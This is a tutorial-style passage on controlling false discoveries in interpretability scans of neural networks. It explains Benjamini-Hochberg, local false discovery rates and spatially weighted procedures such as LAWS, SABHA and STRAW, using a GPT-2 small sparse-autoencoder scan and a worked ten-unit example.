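# Controlling false discoveries in scans of neural networks: weighted p-values and smoothed local false discovery rates

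## Scans, p-values and the false discovery rate

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal computations. Much of it begins with a scan, which tests many parts of a network, one hypothesis each, for a link to a stated property or behaviour. A researcher might ask which parts are more active when the model gets an answer wrong, or when it reads French. Even a small network has thousands of parts, and with that many tests, some parts will look linked by chance alone.

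Geneticists and brain-imaging researchers ran into this difficulty earlier, and statisticians built methods for them that limit the share of false findings. Some of these methods also use the location of each test, so a point in the brain needs less evidence of its own if nearby points show signs of an effect. These methods might be useful for neural networks too, but it is not obvious which parts of a network count as close to each other, or whether the methods' statistical assumptions hold there.

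### A scan of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but interpretability researchers still use it because they know it well. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each place in the sequence is a token position. At every token position, the model holds a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it through 12 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. A unit is one coordinate of such an internal vector, or one neuron inside a layer.

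Single units are awkward to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a combination of many learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

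Here b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a non-negative number giving the strength of that direction in x. Training penalises large values of f, so nearly all of them are zero on any one input. A feature is a direction together with its activation f(x). In 2024 Joseph Bloom published a set of these autoencoders for GPT-2 small in the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 features, 32 for every coordinate of the residual stream. At layer 8, about 65 features are active on an average token.

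In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used the layer-8 autoencoder to look for features that behave differently when the model makes a mistake. All 300 of their prompts set the same puzzle. The model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small got 239 prompts right and 61 wrong. For each prompt, they averaged each feature's activation at the input to layer 8 over the last three token positions, giving a table with 300 rows, one per prompt, and 24,576 columns, one per feature. They then ran a Welch t-test on every column to compare the feature's mean activation on failed and successful prompts.

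Each test has its own null hypothesis, or null for short, which is that the feature's average activation is the same whether the model fails or succeeds. A feature for which this is true is also called a null. Rejecting a null means reporting the feature as a finding.

The same study also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. This probe was a logistic regression that predicted failure from the 768 raw coordinates. Given one failed and one successful prompt, it ranked the failed one as riskier about 93% of the time, and a regression on the 100 most different features did equally well. A single probe like this shows that the information is somewhere in the vector, but it doesn't produce a list of parts that could contain false entries. Training a separate probe for each layer and token position and reporting the ones that work does produce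 such a list.

### What a p-value measures

A p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It follows that a true null has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If no feature in the GPT-2 scan had any link to failure, 24,576 tests would still produce about 1,229 "significant" features on average. (The actual count would run somewhat lower, since a feature that stays silent on all 300 prompts gives no usable test.)

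*The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, sets out the American Statistical Association's position that a p-value describes how well data fit a hypothesis. People often mistake it for the probability that the null is true, but the statement explains that converting a p-value into that probability requires further information. It also asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, because nobody can interpret a selected p-value without knowing what it was selected from.

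The advice applies even where a study computes no p-values. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language (2026)* describes an exploratory search through 16,384 sparse features for ones that respond to particular kinds of philosophical prompt. One feature was active on 9% of the paradoxes and on none of the other prompts, but with so many features and a small set of prompts, some feature may well show such a pattern by chance. The study also used the same prompts to choose the features and to display them. The paper therefore calls the features correlational candidates.

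A small p-value also doesn't show why a feature's activation differs between failed and successful prompts. The strongest result in the GPT-2 scan was feature 17,491, with a mean activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatic label on a public feature browser concerns cryptographic keys. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that it barely activated unless the object in the sentence was "the keys", and that the model got 42 of those 45 prompts wrong. Rejecting the null is therefore correct for this feature, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature represents failure. Statistical error rates count only errors about the null, so they would not include that mistake.

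### From familywise error to the false discovery rate

Suppose a scan rejects R nulls, and V of those rejections are mistakes. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one mistake (V ≥ 1). The simplest way to hold it below 0.05 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m. For 24,576 tests, the cutoff is about 0.000002. Holm's procedure is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. In the GPT-2 scan, 146 features passed Holm's procedure.

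Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that in many studies the number of false rejections matters less than their share of all rejections. That share, V/R, is the false discovery proportion (FDP), which is set to zero when a study rejects nothing. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value over repetitions of the study. They chose to control the average because, if every null is true, a single rejection makes the FDP equal to 1, so no procedure that ever rejects anything can guarantee a low FDP in every study. It can still guarantee a low average, because studies with no rejections contribute zeros.

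The FDR is never larger than the familywise error rate, because the FDP is 0 in a study with no false discoveries and at most 1 in any other. Any procedure that controls the familywise error rate therefore also controls the FDR, and a researcher who only needs to control the FDR can use a looser cutoff.

Benjamini and Hochberg had screening in mind as one use of the false discovery rate. A laboratory that screens chemicals for possible drugs wants as many candidates as possible, provided that false leads do not overwhelm the follow-up work. Most exploratory scans of networks are similar. A false entry wastes one follow-up experiment, while a cutoff of two in a million may exclude most of the real effects. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the stricter Holm correction because they planned to check every significant feature against its description by hand, which seems reasonable when the claim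 depends on individual named features.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by hand

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most j times the target rate divided by m, and rejects the hypotheses with the j smallest p-values.

Take ten adjacent units, arranged so that units next to each other resemble each other in some way. From unit 1 to unit 10 their p-values are 0.60, 0.030, 0.004, 0.025, 0.040, 0.70, 0.35, 0.022, 0.85 and 0.50. Sorted, they look like this:

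| Rank j | Unit | p-value | Limit at target 0.10 | Limit at target 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

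At a target of 0.10, the fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so BH rejects the nulls for units 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. Unit 8's p-value of 0.022 is above its own limit of 0.020, but BH still rejects its null because units with larger p-values meet their limits. At a target of 0.05, BH rejects only the null for unit 3, as Bonferroni would at either level.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of rejections that are mistakes. With a cutoff of 0.040, ten true nulls would produce 10 × 0.040 = 0.4 rejections on average. The cutoff actually produces five, so the estimated share of mistakes is 0.4/5 = 0.08, which is within the target of 0.10. Cutting off at unit 8 would give 0.22/2 = 0.11, which exceeds the target. BH picks the longest list whose estimated share of mistakes is within the target.

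Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, the FDR of this procedure is at most the target times the fraction of hypotheses that are null. This bound applies to the average over many such studies, so it does not guarantee that any particular list of five is 90% correct.

The gain from BH over familywise control grows with the number of findings. In the GPT-2 scan, BH at 0.05 would have selected at least the 146 features that passed Holm, so its cutoff would have been at least 0.05 × 146/24,576, or about 0.0003, which is 146 times the Bonferroni cutoff.

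None of this takes the units' locations into account. Unit 8 ranks above three of the four units from 2 to 5, even though those four are adjacent and all have small p-values, while unit 8's neighbors have p-values of 0.35 and 0.85. Weighted procedures would treat these units differently, because they divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where signals seem more common.

### The probability that one finding is false

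A researcher about to spend a week on one feature wants to know the chance that this feature is a null. The usual way to pose the question is the two-group model, which Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, applied to gene studies. It supposes that each hypothesis is a signal with probability π and a null with probability 1 − π. Test statistics z have density f₁(z) among signals and f₀(z) among nulls. Bayes' rule then gives the local false discovery rate (lfdr), the probability that a hypothesis is null given its test statistic:

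lfdr(z) = (1 − π)·f₀(z) / ((1 − π)·f₀(z) + π·f₁(z))

Suppose that 5% of features are signals, and that one feature has a test statistic 40 times as likely under f₁ as under f₀. Its lfdr is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 40), or about 0.32. The feature still has roughly one chance in three of being null, despite the 40-to-1 evidence, because nulls outnumber signals 19 to 1. Efron suggested reporting only cases with an lfdr of 0.20 or less. When at least 90% of hypotheses are null, this requires a likelihood ratio of at least 36, whereas a conventional single test requires a ratio of about 3.

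In practice π and the densities are unknown, but a large scan supplies the data to estimate them. Efron's example compares 6,033 genes between prostate cancer patients and healthy men. Seventeen genes had z-values between 3.1 and 3.3, where about 2.68 null genes were expected. Dividing 2.68 by 17 gives 0.16, a crude estimate of the lfdr for those genes. A smooth curve fitted to the whole histogram gave 0.24 at the same spot, so the estimate is not reliable to two decimal places.

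Whether a given feature of a trained network is linked to failure is a fixed fact, which makes it hard to interpret the lfdr as the probability that the feature is null. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, avoid this problem by defining the lfdr without a prior, from the relative frequency of nulls at each value of the test statistic. An lfdr of 0.32 then means that about 32% of the features with similar test statistics are null.

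The FDR and the lfdr can differ a great deal within one study. Efron showed that, in the two-group model, the FDR beyond a cutoff is the average of the lfdr over everything beyond that cutoff. For example, nineteen findings with an lfdr of 0.03 and one with an lfdr of 0.40 average just under 0.05, even though the last has a 40% chance of being false. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original article and found settings where BH kept the FDR at 5% while the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time. In his *Rejoinder* (2008) to comments on his article, Efron endorsed using the FDR to decide which findings to report and the lfdr to grade how certain each one is.

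The lfdr can also incorporate outside information. Efron considers a gene with an unremarkable lfdr of 0.40 in a study where 90% of genes are null. If the investigators had good reason beforehand to give this gene an even chance of being a signal, its lfdr falls to 0.069 on the same data.

### Neighbours, clustered signals and correlated noise

Spatial methods take that outside information from a hypothesis's neighbours. They replace the single π with a local signal probability π(s) that can vary with the location s. Cai, Sun and Xia assume in *LAWS* that π(s) changes smoothly over most of the space, so the tests near s carry information about π(s).

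In a brain scan, the neighbours of a voxel, a small cube of tissue, are the voxels that touch it. In a text, the neighbours of a token position are the positions before and after it. Sparse features have no spatial position, but two of them can count as neighbours when their directions nearly coincide. Neuronpedia, the public feature browser, lists the features most similar to the one on view by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Neighbours are harder to define for neurons within a layer. Swapping two neurons together with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so their numbering is arbitrary and consecutive numbers don't make two neurons neighbours.

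Neighbouring p-values can be small together for two reasons, which discussions of "dependence" often conflate. Signals may cluster, so that a location is more likely to be a true signal if its neighbours are. Noise may also be correlated, so that when chance raises one test statistic, it raises the neighbouring ones too. Genetics has examples of both. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, a reply to Efron, notes that the duplication or deletion of a chromosome region can change the expression of a whole run of genes, which produces a cluster of real effects. Wang, Yan and Li (2023), in *STRAW*, point to neighbouring genetic markers that people tend to inherit together, so that measurements at those markers are correlated whether or not any of them matters for the disease. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Controlling False Discovery in Arbitrarily Structured Hypothesis Spaces via Reproducing Kernels*, make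 a related distinction between relations, which are any sense in which hypotheses belong together, and dependencies, which are formal statements about joint probabilities. Relations can be useful even when nobody has specified the dependencies.

Correlated noise is hard to avoid in a network scan because the scan tests every feature on the same prompts. Suppose two features with similar directions both respond to sentences about schools, and the failed prompts include more schools than the successful ones by chance. Both features will get small p-values, and a method that uses results from neighbouring features may treat each as support for the other. Both results would probably disappear with a new set of prompts, whereas a real cluster should reappear.

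The two can also occur together. In the GPT-2 scan, the ten largest differences were all between 2.66 and 2.93 standard deviations. If the 45 sentences about keys produced all ten differences, as seems likely, then all ten nulls are false, but the discoveries reflect a single fact about the prompts.

Clustered signals make π(s) worth estimating. Correlated noise makes the results of a single study less predictable, even when the averages over many studies are correct. In the extreme case where all 24,576 features were null and exact copies of one another, the expected number of p-values below 0.05 would still be 1,229, but one scan in twenty would produce 24,576 of them and the rest would produce none. BH at a target of 0.10 would reject every hypothesis in a tenth of the scans and nothing in the others, so its FDR would be exactly 0.10, but its FDP in any one scan would be either 0 or 1.

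Efron simulated a milder and more realistic case with 3,000 tests, 2,700 of them nulls, and correlations about as strong as in a breast cancer gene study. Over 1,000 repetitions, BH kept the average FDP at 0.091, below its target of 0.10. He then sorted the repetitions by the width of the central peak in the histogram of test statistics, which correlated noise can widen or narrow. The FDP averaged 0.03 in the 5% of repetitions with the narrowest peaks and 0.29 in the 5% with the widest. The FDP of a single scan can therefore be far from the average, and the width of the peak gives a researcher some indication of whether it is high or low.

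## How neighbours change the evidence required

In the two-group model, a feature with a likelihood ratio of 40 had an lfdr of 0.32 when π, the prior probability of a signal, was 0.05. If half of the features in its neighbourhood are signals, π becomes 0.5 and the same test statistic gives an lfdr of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 40), or about 0.024.

The formula is easier to work with as odds. Dividing the probability that the feature is a null by the probability that it is a signal gives

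lfdr/(1 − lfdr) = ((1 − π)/π) × (f₀(z)/f₁(z))

The first factor depends only on where the hypothesis is, and the second only on its test statistic. An lfdr of 0.20 or less means the odds that the hypothesis is null are at most 1 to 4, so the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀ must be at least 4(1 − π)/π. This minimum is 76 when π is 0.05 and 4 when π is 0.5. Weighted p-values can make this adjustment without requiring f₁ to be known.

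### Weights chosen before the scan

The basic version is the weighted Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, which *False discovery control with p-value weighting* (Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman, 2006) introduced for researchers with prior information about their hypotheses. The researcher gives each hypothesis a positive weight, chosen so that the weights average one. They then divide each p-value by its weight and apply ordinary BH to the results. A p-value of 0.02 counts as 0.01 if its weight is 2, and as 0.04 if its weight is 0.5.

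The motivating case for weighted p-values is a researcher who can split the hypotheses into two equal halves, one more promising than the other, and wants a looser p-value cutoff in the promising half. If the two cutoffs are 0.003 and 0.001, giving the halves weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and using a single cutoff of 0.002 has the same effect.

The weights have to average one so that weighting redistributes false positives among the tests without adding to them. A null's p-value is uniformly distributed, so the chance that p/w falls below a cutoff t is w × t. Adding these chances over m nulls gives t times the sum of the weights. Because the weights average one, this equals m × t, the same expected number of false positives as without weights.

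Favouring a small group of hypotheses makes it only slightly harder to reject the others. Suppose a researcher gives a tenth of the features in a scan a p-value cutoff ten times as high as that of the rest. The weights are then 5.26 for the chosen features and 0.526 for the others. The cutoff for the others falls to a little over half its previous value, which makes no difference to a feature with a p-value of 10⁻⁸. Genovese and colleagues found that good guesses about which hypotheses to favour raise power and that poor ones lower it only slightly, as long as the weights are not too large.

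The guesses must not come from the p-values under test. In brain imaging they could come from pilot data or earlier studies, and in a network scan from a previous scan with different prompts. Often no such source exists, so spatial procedures estimate the weights from the scan itself, which makes the error rate harder to guarantee.

### From the lfdr to the LAWS weight

If the tests were independent and all the quantities in the model were known, ranking hypotheses by their lfdr, with the local signal probability π(s) in place of π, would give the best list for a given FDR. Cai and colleagues took this ranking as their ideal, but noted that it does not handle dependent tests and that f₁ is very hard to estimate when it can vary from place to place.

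Their procedure, locally adaptive weighting and screening (LAWS), keeps the first factor of the odds formula and puts the p-value in place of f₀/f₁:

weighted p-value = p(s) × (1 − π(s))/π(s)

with anything above 1 set to 1. This amounts to dividing the p-value by a weight of π(s)/(1 − π(s)), which is the prior odds that the hypothesis is a signal.

The p-value is only a stand-in for f₀/f₁, though often a fair one. In a two-sided z-test where true signals are centred 2.5 standard errors from zero, a p-value of 0.040 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 in favour of a signal, and a p-value of 0.004 to a ratio of about 29. The evidence grows about eightfold when the p-value falls tenfold, so ranking by either measure will usually give much the same order. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution discards some information. The LAWS weight does not account for signals being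 stronger in one region than in another.

### Where each procedure allows false positives

Li and Barber (2016), in *Multiple testing with the structure adaptive Benjamini-Hochberg algorithm*, had earlier proposed a different weight, 1/(1 − π(s)), in their SABHA procedure. SABHA multiplies each p-value by the estimated probability that the hypothesis is null, then applies the usual BH limits. It never rejects a hypothesis whose p-value is above a fixed ceiling τ.

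The two weights look alike but behave very differently where signals are rare:

| π(s) | SABHA weight | LAWS weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. The SABHA weight is 10% larger at a location with π(s) = 0.1 than at one with π(s) = 0.01, while the LAWS weight is 11 times as large. The two procedures give more similar weight ratios among locations where most hypotheses are signals.

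The weights also differ in how many false positives they allow at each location. A location is null with probability 1 − π(s), and a null is rejected with probability w(s) × t, so the expected number is (1 − π(s)) × w(s) × t. Without weights, as in BH, this is (1 − π(s)) × t, which is largest where signals are rarest. With SABHA weights it is t at every location. With LAWS weights it is π(s) × t, which is largest where signals are most common and a looser cutoff can find the most additional true signals.

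In the ten-unit example, suppose π(s) is 0.6 for units 2 to 5, the run of small p-values, and 0.1 for the other six. At each procedure's cutoff, units 2 to 5 then account for 23% of the expected false positives under BH, 40% under SABHA and 80% under LAWS.

### The ten units again

Like BH, LAWS chooses its cutoff by estimating the share of rejections that are mistakes. At a cutoff of t on the weighted p-values, the expected number of false positives is t times the sum of π(s) over all locations. For each j, LAWS therefore estimates the share by multiplying the j-th smallest weighted p-value by this sum and dividing by j. It then finds the largest j for which the estimate is within the target and rejects the j hypotheses with the smallest weighted p-values.

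The sum of π(s) over the ten units is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.1 = 3.0. Weighting multiplies the p-values of units 2 to 5 by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and those of the other six units by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

| Rank j | Unit | p-value | Multiplier | Weighted p-value | Expected false positives | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.004 | 0.67 | 0.0027 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.67 | 0.0167 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
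| 3 | 2 | 0.030 | 0.67 | 0.0200 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.67 | 0.0267 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.022 | 9 | 0.198 | 0.594 | 0.119 |
| 6–10 | 7, 10, 1, 6, 9 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 9 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.50 to 0.30 |

At a target of 0.05, LAWS rejects the nulls for units 2, 3, 4 and 5, whereas BH rejects only the null for unit 3. At a target of 0.10, BH rejects five nulls, including the one for unit 8. LAWS still rejects four, because adding the isolated unit 8 would raise the estimated share of false discoveries to 0.119.

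The evidence required now differs greatly between locations. At a target of 0.05, unit 5 would have stayed on the list with a p-value as large as 0.10, while unit 8 would have needed a p-value of about 0.009 or lower to join it. This gap comes entirely from setting π(s) to 0.6 and 0.1, so the list's reliability depends on how accurate those two values are.

With the same π(s), SABHA rejects more units than LAWS. It multiplies the p-values of units 2 to 5 by 0.4 and the others by 0.9. The five smallest products are 0.0016, 0.010, 0.012, 0.016 and 0.0198, the last one belonging to unit 8. The BH limits at a target of 0.05 are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so SABHA rejects all five. Unit 8 ranks just behind unit 5 under SABHA but far behind it under LAWS. If signals are centred 2.5 standard errors from zero, as before, the lfdr is about 0.57 for unit 8 and 0.15 for unit 5, so LAWS has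 the better ranking here.

The LAWS weights can also be used in the weighted BH procedure. Scaled to average one, they are 2.25 for units 2 to 5 and 0.167 for the rest. The same four units pass at a target of 0.05, but the estimated share of mistakes is 0.044 instead of 0.020. The estimate is higher because weighted BH counts every hypothesis as null, including those in a region where 60% are thought to be signals. Liang, Cai and colleagues call weighted BH overly conservative in *A Locally Adaptive Algorithm for Multiple Testing with Network Structure* and use a LAWS-type threshold in their own procedure.

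### Estimating π(s) by counting large p-values

In a real scan π(s) is unknown, and LAWS estimates it from the hypotheses with large p-values. Signals rarely have large p-values, so nearly all p-values above some level τ, such as 0.5, should come from nulls. Half of all nulls have p-values above 0.5. If 30 out of 100 features have p-values above 0.5, then about 60 of the 100 are probably nulls, and π is about 0.4.

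That calculation, which Storey introduced for a whole study, gives one π for every hypothesis. LAWS makes it local by kernel smoothing, which means averaging over nearby locations with weights that fall with distance:

π̂(s) = 1 − A(s)/((1 − τ) × B(s))

Here B(s) is the sum of the kernel weights of all locations around s, and A(s) is the same sum over only the locations with p-values above τ. The kernel weight is 1 at s and, with a Gaussian kernel, falls to 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. B(s) therefore works as an effective number of observations at s.

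With a bandwidth of one unit and τ = 0.5, the kernel weights around unit 3 add up to about 2.50. Of the units with p-values above 0.5, only unit 1 (weight 0.135) and unit 6 (weight 0.011) are close enough to matter. Their weights add up to 0.146, so the estimate is 1 − 0.146/(0.5 × 2.50), or about 0.88.

The estimate tends to be too low where there are signals, because some signals have large p-values. Suppose that 60% of the hypotheses in a region are signals and that a tenth of those signals have p-values above 0.5. The share of all p-values above 0.5 is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the estimate is 1 − 0.26/0.5 = 0.48 instead of 0.6. Cai and colleagues consider underestimation safe because it makes the procedure more cautious.

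Raising τ reduces this bias, but leaves fewer p-values to count. Cai and colleagues choose τ from the data by running BH at a very lax target of 0.9 and using its cutoff. By the usual reasoning about BH, about 90% of the hypotheses below that cutoff should be null, and the share of nulls above it should be higher still. In one of their two-dimensional simulations, τ ranged from about 0.38 to 0.47. Liang and colleagues use the same method with a target of 0.8.

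### How far to look for neighbours

The bandwidth has a large effect on the weights, and the effect is extreme in the ten-unit example. With a bandwidth of one unit, unit 3 has an estimated π(s) of 0.88 and a LAWS weight of about 7.5. With half that bandwidth, the average depends almost entirely on units 2, 3 and 4, which all have small p-values, so the estimate rises to 0.9995 and the weight to about 1,900. Dividing by that weight would turn a p-value of 0.4 into 0.0002.

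A very large bandwidth has the opposite effect, giving every unit the same estimate. Three of the ten p-values are above 0.5, so this estimate is 1 − 3/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4. When π(s) is the same everywhere, LAWS and SABHA both reduce to ordinary BH with every p-value multiplied by 1 − π. At a target of 0.05, this rejects the same five units that BH rejected at 0.10, including unit 8. The procedure still adjusts for the number of signals but no longer uses their location.

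LAWS keeps π̂(s) between 0.00001 and 0.99999 so that the weights stay finite. The weights can still range from about 0.00001 to about 100,000, so these limits offer little protection against a bandwidth that is too small. Where the p-values near s happen to be slightly high, the raw estimate is negative and LAWS sets it to 0.00001, so a hypothesis there would need a p-value well below one in a million to be reported.

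Cai and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically with a cross-validation routine from an R package for kernel estimation. Liang and colleagues use another automatic rule, designed for estimating the density of a set of numbers. Their distances can be in any units, so they first rescale them to have an interquartile range similar to that of the test statistics. This rescaling is a practical convention, and the resulting bandwidth need not match the distance over which signals cluster in a given network. A researcher could halve or double the bandwidth and check how much the list changes.

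### STRAW

Counting p-values above τ treats a p-value of 0.001 and a p-value of 0.4 as equally good signs of a signal nearby. Wang, Yan and Li designed structure-adaptive weighting (STRAW) to use more of the information. It has five steps:

1. Estimate the lfdr at every location from the test statistics.
2. Estimate π(s) by averaging 1 − lfdr over the locations around s, using a Gaussian kernel.
3. For some number k, multiply each p-value by ((1 − π̂(s))/π̂(s))^(1/k).
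4. Sort the weighted p-values and find the largest j for which the estimated share of mistakes is within the target.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of k, and keep the one that gives the most discoveries.

Step 2 works because 1 − lfdr is the probability that a hypothesis is a signal. If these probabilities average 0.6 around s, about 60% of the hypotheses there should be signals. A hypothesis with a p-value of 0.001 has a probability close to 1 in many scans, and one with a p-value of 0.4 has a probability close to 0.

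The accuracy of the average depends on the lfdr estimates that go into it, which require a value of π as well as f₀ and f₁ or an equivalent. If the first pass uses a single π of 0.05 for the whole scan, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 40 contributes 0.68 to the average. In a region where 60% of hypotheses are signals of that strength and the nulls contribute almost nothing, the estimate of π(s) would be about 0.41, which captures much of the cluster but is below the true value of 0.6. In regions with no signals, the average overestimates π(s) because every null contributes a little.

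The threshold in step 4 follows from the same argument as for LAWS. The STRAW weight is (π/(1 − π))^(1/k), so the expected number of false positives at a cutoff t is t times the sum of (1 − π̂(s)) × (π̂(s)/(1 − π̂(s)))^(1/k) over all locations. When k = 1, this sum is the sum of π̂(s), and the weights and threshold are those of LAWS. As k grows, the weights approach 1 and the neighbours have less influence on the ranking.

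With k = 2 in the ten-unit example and π(s) still 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are the square roots of the LAWS weights, 1.22 for units 2 to 5 and 0.33 for the others. The sum in the threshold is 3.76. Unit 5 has the fourth-smallest weighted p-value, 0.0327, and the estimated share of mistakes among the first four is 0.031. Unit 8 is next at 0.066, and including it raises the estimate to 0.066 × 3.76/5, or 0.0496. This is just within a target of 0.05, so k = 2 gives five discoveries, one more than k = 1. With k so large that all the weights are 1, only unit 3 would pass.

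A search over k that included both 1 and 2 would therefore choose k = 2, which would put unit 8 back on the list. Such a search can help because nobody knows in advance how far to trust the neighbours, and a poor choice of k reduces power. But the search uses the same p-values as the test and picks whichever k happens to make the list longest, so it can add findings such as an isolated unit with a moderate p-value.

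### A smoothed lfdr is a prior

STRAW uses the smoothed lfdr only to set the weight, and each hypothesis must still pass on its own p-value. A low smoothed lfdr at s means that a hypothesis drawn from the neighbourhood of s would probably be a signal. Stopping after step 2 and reporting every location with a low smoothed lfdr would be simpler, but it would omit the test of each individual hypothesis.

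A unit in the middle of a cluster might have a p-value of 0.60 and a smoothed lfdr of 0.20. A rule that reports every unit with a smoothed lfdr of 0.20 or less would include it, although its own data don't support reporting it. With k = 1, STRAW multiplies its p-value by 0.2/0.8 and gets 0.15, which would still be too large for the unit to join the ten-unit list at either target.

Isolated signals have the opposite problem. If a single feature is linked to a behaviour and nothing near it is, its smoothed lfdr could be 0.99, so a rule based on smoothed values would miss it. STRAW with k = 1 multiplies the feature's p-value by 99, so a p-value of one in a million becomes about 0.0001, which could still pass in a scan with many other discoveries.

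Liang and colleagues use a local lfdr to recover the information about f₁ that LAWS leaves out. Their procedure, LASLA, estimates the density of the test statistics around each hypothesis and uses it to calculate an lfdr. It then finds the lfdr cutoff at which the average lfdr over the list reaches the target. Each hypothesis's weight is the p-value of the least extreme test statistic that would meet that cutoff. A feature that would need a z-value of 2 gets a weight of 0.023, and one that would need 3 gets 0.0013. LASLA does this calculation separately for positive and negative values, which would help in a scan where most of the linked features are more active on failed prompts.

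LASLA also needs only a table of distances between pairs of hypotheses. Its main application is to genetic markers, where the distance between two markers is 1 minus their squared correlation. A researcher could supply the cosine similarities between sparse features in the same form.

### P-values that raise their own weight

LAWS and STRAW both estimate π(s) with a kernel-weighted average that includes the hypothesis at s and gives it the largest weight. A small p-value at s therefore counts twice, as evidence about s and as evidence about its neighbourhood.

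With a bandwidth of one unit and τ = 0.5, the LAWS estimate of π(s) for unit 8 is 0.41 when unit 8's own p-value is included and 0.008 when it is left out. Leaving it out lowers the weight from 0.68 to less than 0.01, so almost all of the apparent support from unit 8's neighbourhood came from its own p-value.

Moving the p-value at s from above τ to below it raises the LAWS estimate by 1/((1 − τ) × B(s)), where B(s) is the effective number of observations in the average, so the effect is smaller when the average covers more locations. With τ = 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.8 when B(s) is 2.5 and by 0.02 when B(s) is 100. Even a rise of 0.02 can matter, since an increase from 0.01 to 0.03 triples the weight.

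LAWS has some protection against this because its estimate depends only on whether each p-value is above τ. A null with a p-value of 0.001 gets no more weight than it would with a p-value of 0.3. Li and Barber formally require this for their main result on independent tests. The weights may depend on the exact size of p-values above τ, but not on the exact size of those below it, which are the only ones SABHA can reject.

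STRAW lacks that protection, because 1 − lfdr keeps growing as the p-value shrinks. Suppose a null has a 1 − lfdr of 0.9 by chance, while its neighbours all have 0.02. With 2.5 effective observations, π̂(s) is 0.37 instead of 0.02, and with k = 1 the weight is 29 times what it would be based on the neighbours alone. With 100 effective observations, the weight is only about 1.5 times as large. Larger values of k reduce the effect further.

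Ignatiadis and Huber (2017), in *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing*, demonstrated the problem with an older procedure for hypotheses that come in groups, such as the layers of a network. The procedure estimates the share of signals in each group by counting large p-values, and its weights have the same form as those of LAWS. When they simulated 10,000 independent tests in which every hypothesis was null and divided them into groups, the FDR exceeded its target of 0.2 and rose with the number of groups. By chance, some groups contained more small p-values than expected, and the procedure gave those groups extra weight.

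Their remedy, cross-weighting, randomly divides the hypotheses into folds, five in this simulation. It calculates the weights for each fold using only the p-values in the other folds, so no p-value can influence its own weight. This brought the FDR back within the target for any number of groups. Liang and colleagues use a simpler version in LASLA, which leaves hypothesis i out of the sums that estimate its own π(s).

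Leaving a feature's own p-value out of the calculation of its weight does not help against correlated noise. When two features with nearly identical directions both get small p-values by chance, each p-value raises the other feature's weight almost as much as it would have raised its own feature's weight.

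## What the proofs guarantee and assume

BH keeps the FDR within its target when the tests are independent. The proof takes only a few lines and is useful here because one step fails when the noise is correlated and another fails when the weights are estimated.

### The proof for independent tests

In a scan of m tests with a target FDR of α, each true null i adds 1/R to the FDP if BH rejects it and nothing otherwise, where R is the total number of rejections. The FDR is the sum of the average contributions of all the true nulls.

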